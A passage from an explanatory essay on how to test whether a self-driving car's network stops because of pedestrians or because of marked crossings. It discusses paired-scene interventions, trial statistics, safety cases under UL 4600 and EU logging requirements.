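Only the two middle rows distinguish the networks. Both networks stop in the first row, the scene a manufacturer is most likely to show. The experimenter should then replace the woman with a litter bin of the same height, to see whether the car responds to people or to any upright object. Suppose that in 200 pairs of scenes, identical except for the pedestrian, the car stops 198 times with the pedestrian and 6 times without. This is strong evidence that pedestrians cause the stops in scenes like these. The two failures to stop for a pedestrian may be more informative than the 198 successes if they have something in common, such as a low sun.

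Such a result still depends on the simulator and the choice of scenes. It wouldn't show whether the planner or a backup system applied the brakes unless the experimenter switched the backup off. It would also provide no evidence about people left out of the scenes. The EU regulation names wheelchair users among the road users that a car may have to detect, but a network could stop for 198 walking adults without having learned anything about wheelchair users.

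A test record is the most direct support for the claim that the car yields. If the real car passes 299 independent trials on a track with the pedestrian in plain view and crossing at walking pace, an assessor can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in those conditions. One failure in a hundred would be far too many in a city, so the trials have to form part of a larger argument. The record also doesn't show why the car yielded. If every trial used a marked crossing, the network that relies on crossings would have passed them all.

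In a safety case, the record would support the claim that the car yields under stated conditions, and the interventions would support the claim that it yields because of pedestrians. The attention map would mainly help explain how engineers chose what to test. Removing it would weaken the argument little, provided that the interventions covered the same scenes. The manufacturer would also have to repeat the interventions after retraining the network. The European Commission already requires the car's log to identify the software version at each recorded occurrence, which would let an investigator match a crash to that version's tests.

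A manufacturer can then test the claim further using cars in service. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For this claim, the manufacturer could count how often its cars brake at empty crossings, and how often they pass close to a person on an unmarked stretch of road without slowing. If both numbers were high, the cars would be responding to crossings rather than to people, regardless of what their attention maps had shown.
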